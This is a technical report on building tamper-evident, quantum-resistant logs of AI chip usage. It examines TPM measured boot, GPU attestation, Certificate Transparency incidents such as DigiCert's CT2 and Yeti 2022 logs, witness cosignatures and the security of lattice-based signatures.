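TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source firmware, gives this formula with m written out as the hash of the data. The formula produces the hash chain from the first section, with measurements as its entries and its head held in the register. The register stays the same size however long the chain grows. The list of measurements, called the event log, is stored in the computer's ordinary memory, where the operator can edit it.

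Suppose that a server starts three pieces of software and records them all in one register. (Real computers spread them over several.) The values here are invented:

```
event            measurement     register afterwards
(power on)                       r₀ = 0000 ... 0000
1 firmware       m₁ = 5b1e ...   r₁ = H(r₀ || m₁) = c3a0 ...
2 boot loader    m₂ = 81d4 ...   r₂ = H(r₁ || m₂) = 07f9 ...
3 Linux kernel   m₃ = e62c ...   r₃ = H(r₂ || m₃) = 4ab8 ...
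```

A verifier who has the event log and the register value replays the log. They start from r₀, apply the formula to m₁, m₂ and m₃, and check that the result matches the register value. They then look up each measurement in a list of approved software. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, real event logs also contain informational entries that don't extend any register. The verifier has to skip these in the replay and shouldn't rely on them, because the register doesn't protect them against changes.

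Suppose the operator installs a modified boot loader with the measurement m₂′. The firmware measures the boot loader before running it, so the register already holds H(r₁ || m₂′) when the modified code starts. If the operator leaves the event log as it is, the verifier finds an unapproved measurement. If the operator changes m₂′ back to m₂ in the log, the replay gives r₃ but the register holds a different value. The modified loader can still extend the register any number of times, but bringing it back to r₃ would require finding a preimage of r₃.

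This argument assumes that the first code to run measures the next piece correctly. If the operator can replace that first code, the replacement can report m₂ while starting any other software, and the chain will record the false measurement. Manufacturers usually protect the first code with a signature or with read-only memory, so the firmware signature that Shavit's scheme depends on matters here too.

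The registers also lose their contents when the computer restarts. Microsoft's documentation describes the first 16 registers as trustworthy because only a reset of the entire TPM can clear them, but an operator with physical access may be able to cause that reset. In 2007 researchers showed that connecting one pin of a TPM to ground reset the module while the computer kept running. The operator could then extend the empty registers with m₁, m₂ and m₃ and reach r₃ without running the approved software, forging a signature or exploiting a weakness in the hash. This attack works on separate TPM chips with an exposed reset line and is harder when the TPM is part of the main processor.

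### How a remote verifier gets the register value

A remote verifier can't read the module's registers directly, so the module sends a quote, a signed statement of their contents. The verifier chooses which registers to include and sends a nonce. The module hashes the chosen register values together and signs that hash, the nonce and some information about its own state, including a count of its resets. It signs with an attestation key, whose private half never leaves the module. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the event log and compares the result with the quote. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe this workflow for equipment such as routers in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. A companion standard from the IETF, which sets internet standards, specifies how a verifier requests a quote.

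The verifier also needs to know that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM has a second key pair, the endorsement key, which the manufacturer certifies. To enrol an attestation key, the verifier encrypts a secret to the endorsement key so that the TPM will release the secret only if it also holds the attestation key.

The hash chain no longer helps this verifier if an attacker can forge the quote's signature. An operator who has started the modified boot loader can write an event log containing m₁, m₂ and m₃, compute r₃ with three hashes, put r₃ and the verifier's nonce in a quote, and forge the signature. The log replays correctly and the nonce is fresh. The real register still holds the value computed from the modified boot loader's measurement, but the verifier never sees it. Most attestation keys in use are RSA or elliptic-curve keys, so a break of classical signatures is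 enough to forge a quote.

In measured boot the head stays in the operator's building, and only the signature links the value r₃ to the module. A verifier who received a genuine quote before the break and kept it has a copy of the head. The operator can't later change the entries that quote covered, but can invent any entries after them.

### Checks that need no signature

The module can use its register values without disclosing them. In a process called sealing, it stores a secret and releases it only if certain registers hold specified values. BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, can seal a disk's key this way, so that a computer with a modified boot loader doesn't get the key. The module compares the values internally and signs nothing. It normally protects the sealed secret with symmetric encryption, which Shor's algorithm doesn't affect.

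An inspectorate could seal a secret to the register values of an approved logging program. If the server could later use the secret, that would be evidence that the approved program had started on it at least once. This evidence is weaker than a quote, because once the module releases the secret into ordinary memory, anyone who copies it from there can use it with other software. Some systems also accept any register values signed by the software maker, to avoid resealing the secret after each update. On those systems, anyone who could forge that signature could approve a malicious program, and the module would release the secret to it.

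Alternatively, an inspector can read the registers on site. Any local program can read a TPM's register values, without a signature, and the inspector can replay the event log and compare the result with them. As with Shavit's chips, the inspector has to know that this is the right module and that nothing sits between it and the reader. Values obtained through the server's own operating system can't be trusted, because a modified one could return r₃. The inspector would also need seals on the case or other evidence that nobody had reset the module by hand.

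### A log that keeps growing after boot

The firmware finishes its event log within seconds of the computer being switched on. Linux can continue the record with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), whose log is one of three kinds that the IETF standard lets a verifier request. Just before a program, library or other file covered by the administrator's policy is used, the kernel hashes it, adds an entry to the IMA log and extends a register, usually number 10. The log grows until the next restart.

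If the log keeps growing, the server may add entries between signing the quote and sending the log. The verifier therefore replays the log one entry at a time until the result equals the quoted value. This confirms every entry up to that point, but later entries cannot be confirmed until the next quote.

IMA entries have no timestamps, but quotes can date them roughly. If the verifier receives one quote at noon and another at one o'clock by its own clock, and the second covers an entry that the first does not, the server added that entry during that hour. This dating relies on the quotes' signatures, so an operator who can forge them can delay an entry or leave it out.

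IMA would be a poor record of what an AI cluster did. It normally measures a file on first use and again only if the file has changed, so a training program can leave the same single entry whether it ran for a minute or a month. Depending on the policy, the log may not include the data the program reads.

A TPM register could also protect a usage log. Every hour, a logging program could hash the entry for GPU-0417 and extend the register with it. The operator could not then change the two o'clock entry without causing a mismatch, and IMA would record which logging program the server had loaded. The entry could still be false, because the operation count would come from the GPU's counters, which can be forged. The logger would also have to send the head to someone before each restart or keep it in the TPM's permanent memory.

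### What an Nvidia GPU signs

A GPU such as the H100 can produce its own signed report, separate from the server's TPM. The report follows SPDM, an industry protocol that lets one component of a computer check another's identity and firmware. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a list of measurements of its firmware and security configuration. The GPU signs the list with an elliptic-curve key that is certified through a chain of certificates leading back to Nvidia. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes and signs for each version of the firmware and driver.

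The report describes the GPU's state but not the work it has done. It includes neither a hash of the model's weights nor an operation count, so a GPU could give the same measurements before and after a month of forbidden training. Monfared and colleagues likewise write that TPMs and Nvidia's Confidential Computing verify where a workload came from and how well the hardware isolates it, but don't reveal how anyone used the chip.

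If Nvidia wrote firmware that recorded usage accurately, the report could support a usage log by showing that a GPU was running that firmware. This again depends on classical signatures in the report, the certificates and the reference values. If those signatures were broken, an operator could forge a clean report for a GPU running any firmware, or for a GPU that doesn't exist.

### Post-quantum keys in hardware

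Version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification added post-quantum algorithms, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). Attestation keys can now use ML-DSA, and endorsement keys can use ML-KEM, a lattice-based method of establishing shared secrets. A log needs both, because someone who had extracted a classical endorsement key could decrypt the enrolment secret without the TPM and register their own attestation key, even one that uses ML-DSA.

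The Trusted Computing Group writes the TPM specifications. Its *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a module "PQC-ready" (ready for post-quantum cryptography) if it meets version 1.07 of the group's profile for PCs, and "PQC-upgradable" if it can reach that level through a secure update in the field. The update must be quantum-safe, because otherwise an attacker could forge one and install false firmware in the TPM. The profile also provides for larger messages between the computer and the module, because post-quantum keys and signatures are longer. As of August 2026 the group had no certification programme for such modules, so buyers had to rely on manufacturers' claims. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* lists a software implementation of version 1.85 of the TPM specification, but for a usage log, a software TPM is only as trustworthy as the environment it runs in.

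Version 1.4 of SPDM added ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA for GPUs and other components. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, which is the part of a chip that all its other security checks rely on. Caliptra 2.0 added an ML-DSA circuit and can check a post-quantum signature on its firmware alongside an elliptic-curve one, so a forger would have to break both. None of this changes chips already in data centres, and a chip that supports a new protocol version may still be using its old keys.

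The US National Security Agency raised this problem on 2 December 2026. It warned that algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime", and that buyers who neglect them now may have to replace the hardware, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. The agency's advisory tells organisations to set up post-quantum roots of trust, then reissue certificates and re-sign firmware, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. It also tells them to isolate and monitor systems they can't upgrade. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that older equipment that can't run quantum-resistant algorithms will be phased out of national security systems by 2030. These rules don't bind commercial AI clusters, whose owners could keep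 using servers with classical attestation keys for as long as they were profitable.

Moving to ML-DSA doesn't entirely remove the risk of being stuck with a weak algorithm. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 is slower than existing methods at the key sizes in use, but that the company called it a limited sign that structured lattices, the kind behind ML-DSA, might have weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that, according to a US official, the NSA's warning concerned a different, undisclosed discovery.

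The NSA therefore also wants systems that can change algorithms later. A root of trust can do this only up to a point, because it has to verify each update with something already in the chip. The agency's approved algorithms, listed in slides by Stern (2026), include the hash-based LMS and XMSS for firmware signatures, SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing, and the newer SHA-3 family for hashing inside hardware. SHA-256 isn't on the list, so a TPM that extends its registers only with SHA-256 would not comply, even if all its signatures were post-quantum.

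## Certificate Transparency: signed tree heads, and a log whose key was exposed in 2020

A TPM keeps the head of its log inside the operator's building. In Certificate Transparency, the system that made signed tree heads common, log operators give the head to anyone who asks. Outsiders keep copies of the heads, and some keep the whole log. These logs record website certificates, but a few have failed in ways that would also matter for an AI usage log.

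### From a certificate to a signed tree head

A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and nearly any of them can issue one for any domain. A mistake by an authority, or an intruder in control of its systems, can therefore produce a certificate that the domain's owner never ordered, and owners used to have little chance of finding out. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed recording all certificates in public logs, which can't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate but let the domain's owner find it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) later revised the design.

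An authority usually submits a certificate to several logs shortly before issuing it. Each log's operator replies with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. The authority puts the SCTs into the finished certificate, and browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject certificates with too few of them. A certificate can therefore be in use before it appears in any log. Because an operator may hand out a signed tree head as old as the merge delay, a bad certificate can circulate for up to twice that delay before anyone can find it in a log.

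The log's operator periodically adds new entries to a Merkle tree and signs the time, the number of entries and the root hash. The 2013 version of Certificate Transparency allows only RSA signatures and signatures on one standard elliptic curve, so every log that follows it would be vulnerable if classical signatures were broken.

Monitors are programs that domain owners, security companies and browser makers run to watch the logs. A monitor fetches the latest signed tree head and verifies the signature. It then downloads all the entries, computes the root itself and compares it with the signed one. After that, it needs only the new entries each time the head changes. Anyone who holds an SCT can also request an inclusion proof after the merge delay has passed. Chrome began auditing SCTs itself in March 2021, according to Ristić's *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*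 (2022).

### Extending a log from four entries to seven

A monitor that keeps the whole log can see for itself that the old entries haven't changed. One that keeps only the heads needs a consistency proof. Suppose it holds the root of the four-entry tree from the first section, now called R₄, where R₄ = H(1 || A || B), and the operator adds e₅, e₆ and e₇. Certificate Transparency splits a tree at the largest power of two below its size, so seven entries become four and three, and the three become two and one. With L₅, L₆ and L₇ as the new leaf hashes, the new nodes are:

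- C = H(1 || L₅ || L₆)
- D = H(1 || C || L₇)
- R₇ = H(1 || R₄ || D)

The consistency proof is the single hash D. The monitor computes H(1 || R₄ || D) using the R₄ it stored earlier and compares the result with the R₇ in the new signed tree head. If they match, the first four entries of the new tree are the same as before, in the same order.

Suppose the operator has replaced e₂ with e₂′ in the new tree. That changes A and therefore R₄, so the new root is H(1 || R₄′ || D). The monitor still holds the old R₄. To pass the monitor's check, the operator would have to send a value D′ for which H(1 || R₄ || D′) equals H(1 || R₄′ || D), which would be a collision in SHA-256. The same is true if the operator deletes one of the four entries, swaps two of them or inserts a new one among them.

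The proof is longer when the old tree isn't a complete branch of the new one. A monitor that last checked the log when it had three entries holds R₃ = H(1 || A || L₃), which appears nowhere in the seven-entry tree. The operator has to send L₃, L₄, A and D. The monitor rebuilds R₃ from A and L₃, which confirms that these two hashes belong to the old tree. It then computes B from L₃ and L₄, R₄ from A and B, and R₇ from R₄ and D. For a log with a billion entries, a consistency proof has at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

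A consistency proof covers only the old entries. The monitor accepts D, a 32-byte value, without seeing the new entries it is supposed to be computed from, so the operator could have picked it at random. Laurie and colleagues therefore require monitors to download the new entries and check that they produce the hashes in the proof.

### Split views

An operator can also keep two trees. Suppose both begin with the same four entries, but the fifth entry records a permitted model in the tree shown to the regulator and something else in the tree shown to a customer. The regulator's tree grows to R₇ and the customer's to R₇′. Both receive valid consistency proofs from R₄, and will keep receiving them as long as the operator keeps the trees separate, because each tree's hashes depend only on its own entries.

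If the regulator and the customer compare heads, they notice at once that the roots differ, although two heads for the same seven entries must have the same root. If one tree has seven entries and the other nine, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two heads. The operator can't produce one without finding a hash collision, since the fifth entries differ. In the 2013 specification, Laurie and colleagues call two conflicting signed tree heads cryptographic proof of a log's misbehaviour. The operator can't deny that both heads are its own, because it signed them.

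Getting observers to compare heads has proved harder than the comparison itself. The 2013 specification expected all clients to exchange heads with one another, a practice called gossip, but left the method to a later document. Version 2.0 still leaves gossip undefined and describes it as an active area of research. The 2013 specification called the logs "untrusted", meaning that nobody would need to take an operator's word, but version 2.0 says that users must treat each log as a trusted third party until someone solves the gossip problem. Having witnesses cosign heads is one attempt to solve it.

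### False accusations and disowned heads

Two conflicting tree heads prove that a log's operator cheated only if nobody else could have signed them. Once quantum computers can forge classical signatures, an outside attacker with access to one can discredit an honest log using its public key and 32 random bytes. The attacker signs those bytes as the root for seven entries and sends the signed head to a monitor. The monitor then has two validly signed heads of the same size with different roots, which the specification treats as proof of cheating. The attacker doesn't need any entries that match the false root. The operator could demand them, but a dishonest operator would do the same, and the attacker could invent seven plausible entries anyway.

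A forged SCT works just as well. It would appear to show that the operator promised to log a certificate and never did.

A single accusation of either kind can be enough to close a log. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal. All six logs with a missing promised entry had to close, as did all four that had signed inconsistent heads. Those four inconsistencies seem to have been accidental. One operator had used a live log's key for a test log, another had botched a recovery, and in 2020 two logs failed because someone had connected a test log to the production database. Browser makers shut these logs down anyway, because they can't tell an operator's mistake from deliberate forgery.

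The opposite problem arises when the operator did sign both heads. If the customer stored R₇′ in 2027 and shows it to the regulator in 2036, after classical signatures have become forgeable, the operator can deny having signed it. The regulator then holds the same two documents as in the false accusation.

Evidence from outside the log might distinguish the two cases. If the customer had deposited R₇′ with a court or a notary in 2027, the deposit would show that the head existed before anyone could have forged its signature. A file kept only on the customer's own disk proves little. Agreement between heads depends less on the signature than disagreement does. If a regulator and a customer both recorded R₇ in 2027 and find in 2036 that their copies match, they saw the same log, even if the signature can no longer be trusted.

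### The exposed key of DigiCert's CT2 log

No one has yet forged a log's signature with a quantum computer. The closest real event is the possible theft of a log's private key, and Ayer's count includes only one such case. On 3 May 2020, Rowley announced for the certificate authority DigiCert that an attacker had broken into its CT2 log's systems the evening before (*CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, 2020).

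DigiCert managed the log's servers with Salt, a program that uses a central machine, the master, to send jobs to the others. Two recently disclosed flaws allowed anyone who could reach the master to give it commands without logging in. When DigiCert set up CT2, the hosting company had no private networks, so the master was open to the whole internet. Another participant in the discussion asked repeatedly why DigiCert hadn't at least restricted access to known addresses, and Rowley answered only that the master had to be public.

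The attacker could have asked the master for the log's signing key. Rowley doubted that this had happened, because the attacker had used the machines to run other services, made no effort to hide and would have needed to know how the system was organised. But DigiCert couldn't prove that the key was safe, so it assumed that the attacker had it. The sequence of events, in Rowley's time zone, was as follows:

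| Time (MST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May, 17:00:02 | DigiCert generates the last head that it later considers good |
| 2 May, about 19:00 | The attacker gets in |
| 3 May, 05:00 | DigiCert publishes the head from 17:00:02 |
| 3 May, 17:00:40 | The log stops accepting entries |
| 19 May | Chrome retires the log |

Rowley first called SCTs issued after 19:00 suspect. Two hours later he moved the cutoff back to 17:00:02, because SCTs issued after that point didn't appear in any tree signed before the break-in. The change probably made two hours of honest SCTs suspect. But a thief can put any time into a forged SCT, so a timestamp from before the break-in doesn't show that an SCT is genuine. If an entry is included in a tree whose head was signed before the break-in, nothing the thief signs later affects that evidence.

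DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) told certificate authorities to replace any SCT that CT2 had issued after five o'clock Mountain Daylight Time (MDT), an hour earlier than the time Rowley gave. DigiCert had planned to stop the log's signing on 1 May, the day before the attack, but postponed this after the industry objected.

Chrome set a later cutoff than DigiCert. O'Brien (2020) announced in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that SCTs in existing certificates would still count if they were dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log had stopped accepting entries. That period included nearly a full day when the attacker may have had the key. When asked why, O'Brien replied that the retirement date only determined which SCTs authorities could still use to meet the rules, and was never an estimate of when the key was misused. An earlier date would have invalidated certificates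 whose owners had done nothing wrong, without protecting users any better. Removing the log from Chrome altogether would have broken millions of certificates.

The other logs provided the protection, because Chrome required each certificate to carry SCTs from at least two logs, one of which had to be in good standing when the browser checked the certificate. Every certificate with an embedded SCT from CT2 also had one from another log that qualified. Ayer (2021) concedes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that someone who stole the key could have forged SCTs for certificates that were never in CT2, but considers this acceptable for the same reason.

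Neither decision appears to have relied on copies held by monitors. Rowley's limit came from DigiCert's own records and Chrome's from the time the log closed, and neither Rowley nor O'Brien mentions the monitors. The monitors' copies would have been useful if somebody had disputed an old entry, because a monitor with a tree head from April could have checked any earlier entry against it, regardless of who had the key in May.

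They would have been less useful for the last hours before the attack. Outsiders first saw the head from 17:00:02 ten hours after the attacker got in, so they had to take DigiCert's word that it predated the attack. The delay in publishing it was probably routine. Roeckx (2022), in *Yeti CT log database issue*, refers to a 12-hour delay between generating and publishing heads at another DigiCert log. If CT2 had the same delay, the newest head outsiders could have held at the time of the attack was about 12 hours old.

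DigiCert had no obvious reason to lie about the break-in, but the operator of a usage log might. By falsely reporting its key stolen, the operator could disown every head it had signed after the claimed date of the theft. Only heads that other people had recorded before that date would still bind it. If a quantum computer could forge its signatures, the operator could disown heads without claiming a theft.

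### A valid signature on a damaged tree

A year later another DigiCert log failed, although its key was safe. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, computed a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log. DigiCert had validly signed a different root for that number of entries.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the tree head. Ayer then flipped each of the 256 bits of the correct hash in turn and found one of the variants in the tree. He reported the single-bit difference on the mailing list for log operators. In hexadecimal, the correct hash begins b72e and the one in the tree begins b62e. A memory fault or a cosmic ray probably caused the change, though nobody can establish that after the fact.

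DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to find a preimage of the damaged hash, so that the entries matched the signed root, or sign a second head that matched the entries. Two different heads for the same number of entries would have looked like a split view. Ayer contrasts this with an earlier fault in the Nimbus 2018 log, where the tree was sound and the operator had only been serving the wrong data, which it could correct. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault, but retired the log from 21 July.

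The monitor would have found the mismatch even if the head had been unsigned, because recomputing a root doesn't require a key. The signature was needed only to show that the bad root came from DigiCert, and in 2021 a valid signature was enough to show that. If the log's signature scheme were broken, the same mismatch could come from either a damaged tree or a forged head, and the monitor would have to find out which root the operator had given everyone else.

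### A log with secret entries and few monitors

Consistency proofs would work unchanged for a usage log. They consist of hashes, and if the operator adds a random number to each entry, they reveal nothing about what the chips computed. The signed tree head does reveal the log's size, however. If the log has one entry per chip per hour, growth of 240,000 entries a day means the operator has 10,000 active chips. Operators who want to keep that number secret could add dummy entries so that the log grows by the same amount every day.

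The check that exposed the error in Yeti 2022 is harder to apply to usage logs because it requires the entries. A monitor that received only the leaf hashes would not have detected the error, because the damaged hash was one of the leaves and the signed root was computed correctly from it. Most monitors of a usage log would receive only leaf hashes. An operator could therefore log 32 random bytes in place of the hash for an hour it wanted to hide, then blame a hardware fault when an inspector asked for the entry years later.

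Inspectors have two ways to deal with this. They can ask for a random sample of entries soon after the operator logs them. By the formula for sampling chips, checking 459 entries gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad leaf if 1 per cent of the leaves are bad. They can also test the excuse as Ayer did. If a single bit of the hash flipped, one of the 256 single-bit variants of the correct hash will match the leaf. A false entry would pass this test with probability about 2^-248. An operator could still blame a larger fault, which nobody could test in this way, so the inspectorate would need a rule that an entry the operator can't reproduce counts against the operator.

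Split views are a greater danger when there are few observers, because a regulator that is the only party receiving tree heads has nobody to compare them with. Other parties could hold heads without being allowed to read the entries. A second government, the customers who rent the chips and an insurer could each store one root a day, which takes less than 12 kilobytes a year. They could read the roots to each other over the telephone, and a match would be just as convincing even if someone could forge the log's signatures.

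SCTs would only partly work for usage logs. In Certificate Transparency, authorities and website owners know which certificates they submitted and can complain if one is missing. The operator of a usage log writes most entries itself, and nobody outside the company has a receipt for a training run the company wants to hide. A customer could receive a signed receipt for each rented job and later demand an inclusion proof for it. But if the signature scheme were broken, the operator could disown the receipt, and a hostile customer could forge one.

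A second log made the loss of CT2 harmless, but it would be little help against a quantum computer. Separate keys protect two logs against someone who steals one key. If both logs use classical signatures, one advance in quantum computing would make both forgeable, and a mathematical attack on ML-DSA would do the same to two logs that rely on it. A usage log that relied on redundancy would need different kinds of signatures, or a second record that needs no signature, such as Merkle roots stored by other people.

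Laurie and colleagues describe how to retire an algorithm in version 2.0. A log can't change its signature scheme or hash function. If either becomes unsafe, the operator has to stop accepting entries, sign a final head and publish it with the log's basic parameters, then start a new log. Clients that have stored the final head can compare later answers with it directly, so they no longer depend on the signature. The operator of a usage log could do the same and make the final head the first entry of a new log with post-quantum signatures.

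Everyone who relies on the old log must receive its final head while the old signature still proves where it came from. The specification permits the operator to destroy the private key afterwards, but this does not protect against Shor's algorithm, which needs only the public key. DigiCert could identify the evening on which its key became unsafe, but the owner of the first suitable quantum computer may not announce it. An operator who waits for proof of a break before freezing the log may therefore act too late.

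## Witness cosignatures and Merkle Tree Certificates: replacing the signatures

The designers of Certificate Transparency never settled how observers should compare tree heads. Many newer logs leave the comparison to witnesses. A client that finds enough cosignatures on a head can assume that other clients see the same log, without contacting any of them. Witnessing relies more on signatures than comparing heads by telephone would, so log developers adopted ML-DSA early, just as new mathematical results were raising doubts about how long it will remain secure.

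### What a witness checks before it cosigns

*Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes how a log's operator obtains a cosignature. It is a specification from C2SP, a community project that maintains specifications for cryptographic software. The witness has a list of logs and their public keys, and for each log it stores the latest head it has cosigned. The operator sends a new signed head, the size of the tree that the witness last cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then takes four steps:

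1. It checks the log's signature on the new head.
2. It checks that the old size matches its own records.
3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the size hasn't changed, it checks that the root hasn't either.
4. It stores the new head, and only then returns a cosignature.

A witness that last cosigned R₄ in the earlier example would receive R₇ and the single hash D, compute H(1 || R₄ || D) and check that the result equals R₇. The witness never sees the entries, so an outside body could witness a secret usage log and learn little more than its size, but it couldn't detect a false entry.

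The witness has to check the old size and store the new head in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests overlap, the witness could cosign a head for nine entries and then overwrite its record with a head for seven. The operator could then get a cosignature for different eighth and ninth entries.

*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, defines what a cosignature means. In the older format, which uses the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519, the witness states that the head was the largest consistent one it had seen for the log at the given time. The newer format uses ML-DSA, also covers the witness's name, and lets a witness sign part of a tree. The time comes from the witness's clock, so the operator can't backdate a cosigned head without a witness's help.

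The protocol does not yet stop an operator from showing current heads to its customers and an old head to the monitors, who read the entries and would always be behind. The specification lists this problem as still under discussion. In a usage log, the inspector would be the one given the old head, and could guard against this by asking the witnesses directly for the log's latest size.

### How many witnesses are enough

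Clients can accept any tree head with cosignatures from k of n witnesses. If they required all n, one broken witness would stop the log. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* mentions quorums but doesn't specify k or n.

Suppose that b of the n witnesses are dishonest or have lost their keys to the operator. To create a split view, the operator shows one version of the log to some of the honest witnesses and another version to the rest. An honest witness cosigns only one of the two heads, while a dishonest one cosigns both. The operator can therefore collect at most (n − b) + 2b = n + b cosignatures, and needs 2k of them. The split view fails as long as

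b < 2k − n

With five witnesses and k = 3, one dishonest witness is enough for a split view. With k = 4, a split view requires three dishonest witnesses, but the log stops whenever two witnesses are offline.

If each of the five witnesses has a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least three keys are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. Independence is a fair assumption for burglaries and bribes but a weaker one for software flaws, because several witnesses may run the same code.

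A signature break would make all five witnesses' Ed25519 keys vulnerable together, so their failures would not be independent. If the chance of such a break in a given year is q, the chance that the quorum fails is roughly q + 1/100,000, where the second term is the chance of three separate key thefts. Adding witnesses reduces only that second term. If q is 1 per cent, a signature break is a thousand times as likely as the three thefts.

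The first quantum computers to break keys might be slow. If each key took a couple of hundred days, one machine would need more than a year and a half to break three, and witnesses that changed their keys every year could retire them before it finished. But changing keys protects only new heads, since a forger can still attack the retired keys.

Breaking the log's own signature scheme could let an outsider disrupt cosigning even if the witnesses' keys were safe, because the protocol authenticates requests only through the log's signature. An outsider who could forge that signature and knew a few of the tree's hashes could submit a head that extends the real log with junk entries. The consistency proof would be valid, so the witness would cosign the head. It would then reject the honest operator's next head, which doesn't contain those entries. The log and its witnesses therefore have to change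 signature schemes together.

The witnesses' stored heads remain useful after the signature scheme is broken. Each witness checked every update to the log with hashes, so the latest root in its files commits to all the earlier entries, and an inspector can obtain that root in person. The protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest head, which doesn't show when an entry was added to the log. Keeping every hourly head with its size and time would take about 420 kilobytes a year. An inspector in 2036 could then ask all five witnesses which root they recorded at three o'clock on 3 November 2026. The k of n rule would work again, because a forger would have to alter the files of several organisations separately.

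### The move to ML-DSA

Both C2SP specifications recommend ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, for new cosignatures. TrustFabric, a team at Google, has added ML-DSA to Tessera, its software for building logs, and plans eventually to deprecate other signatures there. The team's staging witnesses, used for testing, already return ML-DSA-44 cosignatures, and some logs built with Tessera now sign their tree heads with ML-DSA too. Sigstore, which logs signatures on open-source software, built the current version of its log on Tessera and could use the same support. The certificates and software signatures it records would need a separate migration.

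The main drawback of the change is larger signatures. SLH-DSA, the hash-based alternative, has a version with smaller signatures (128s) and a version that signs faster (128f). The US standard FIPS 205 sets the sizes for both. The last column assumes that five witnesses cosign one tree head an hour.

| Scheme | Public key | One signature | Five cosignatures | Five cosignatures an hour, for a year |
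|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 320 bytes | 2.8 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 12,100 bytes | 106 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 39,280 bytes | 344 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes | 85,440 bytes | 748 MB |

This growth is a serious problem for websites, which send signatures with every new connection, but a usage log can easily store the larger signatures. With one entry per chip per hour, the leaf hashes for 10,000 chips take 2.8 gigabytes a year, several times as much as the largest signatures in the table. The designer of a usage log can therefore choose a signature scheme mainly by how long it is likely to last.

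### What ML-DSA relies on

An ML-DSA private key is a pair of vectors, s and e, whose entries are small numbers. The public key consists of a matrix A and, up to some rounding,

t = As + e

in arithmetic modulo 8,380,417. If e were zero, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. With e present, nobody knows an efficient method. This is the learning with errors problem, and cryptographers study it as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

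In ML-DSA-44, A is a 4 × 4 grid of polynomials with 256 coefficients each. Written out in full, it is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of numbers, but each 256 × 256 block consists of shifted copies of one row, with some signs changed, so 4,096 numbers describe the whole matrix. Cryptographers call a lattice with this kind of regularity structured. The lattice's degree is the size of a block (256 here), and its rank is the number of blocks along a side (4 here). The structure makes ML-DSA fast and compact, but an attacker might be able to exploit it.

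### Doubts about lattices in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review in a US competition for further post-quantum signatures. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000. Keys must now be twice as long to give the same security. Anthropic estimates that recovering a key of the smallest size takes 2^38 operations, down from an expected 2^64, while larger keys still can't feasibly be recovered. HAWK's team has since withdrawn it, according to Fernandez. The attack doesn't apply to ML-DSA, which relies on a different lattice problem, but it shows that two years of expert review can miss a weakness of this size.

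A more alarming claim followed on 6 August, when Daniel Simon, whose 1994 work inspired Shor's algorithm, released a draft describing an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm could also solve learning with errors for some parameters. Within days Daniel Apon found a gap in one of the lemmas, and on 15 August Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry published a proof that the method can't work. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that the algorithm discards most of the information it would need after its third step, so a better analysis can't make it work. Simon defended the claim in an October revision and hasn't withdrawn it, but Fernandez finds that the defence doesn't remove the obstruction. Fernandez also points out that refuting one algorithm doesn't prove the problem hard.

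The result Anthropic released on 30 November is different because outside cryptographers have taken it seriously and nobody has reported an error. It is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices of the kind ML-DSA is based on. For a fixed rank, its running time grows roughly as m^(log m), where m is the degree. If the constants were all 1, doubling the degree from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2^64 to 2^81. If an attack's cost were exponential in the degree, the same doubling would square it, for example from 2^128 to 2^256.

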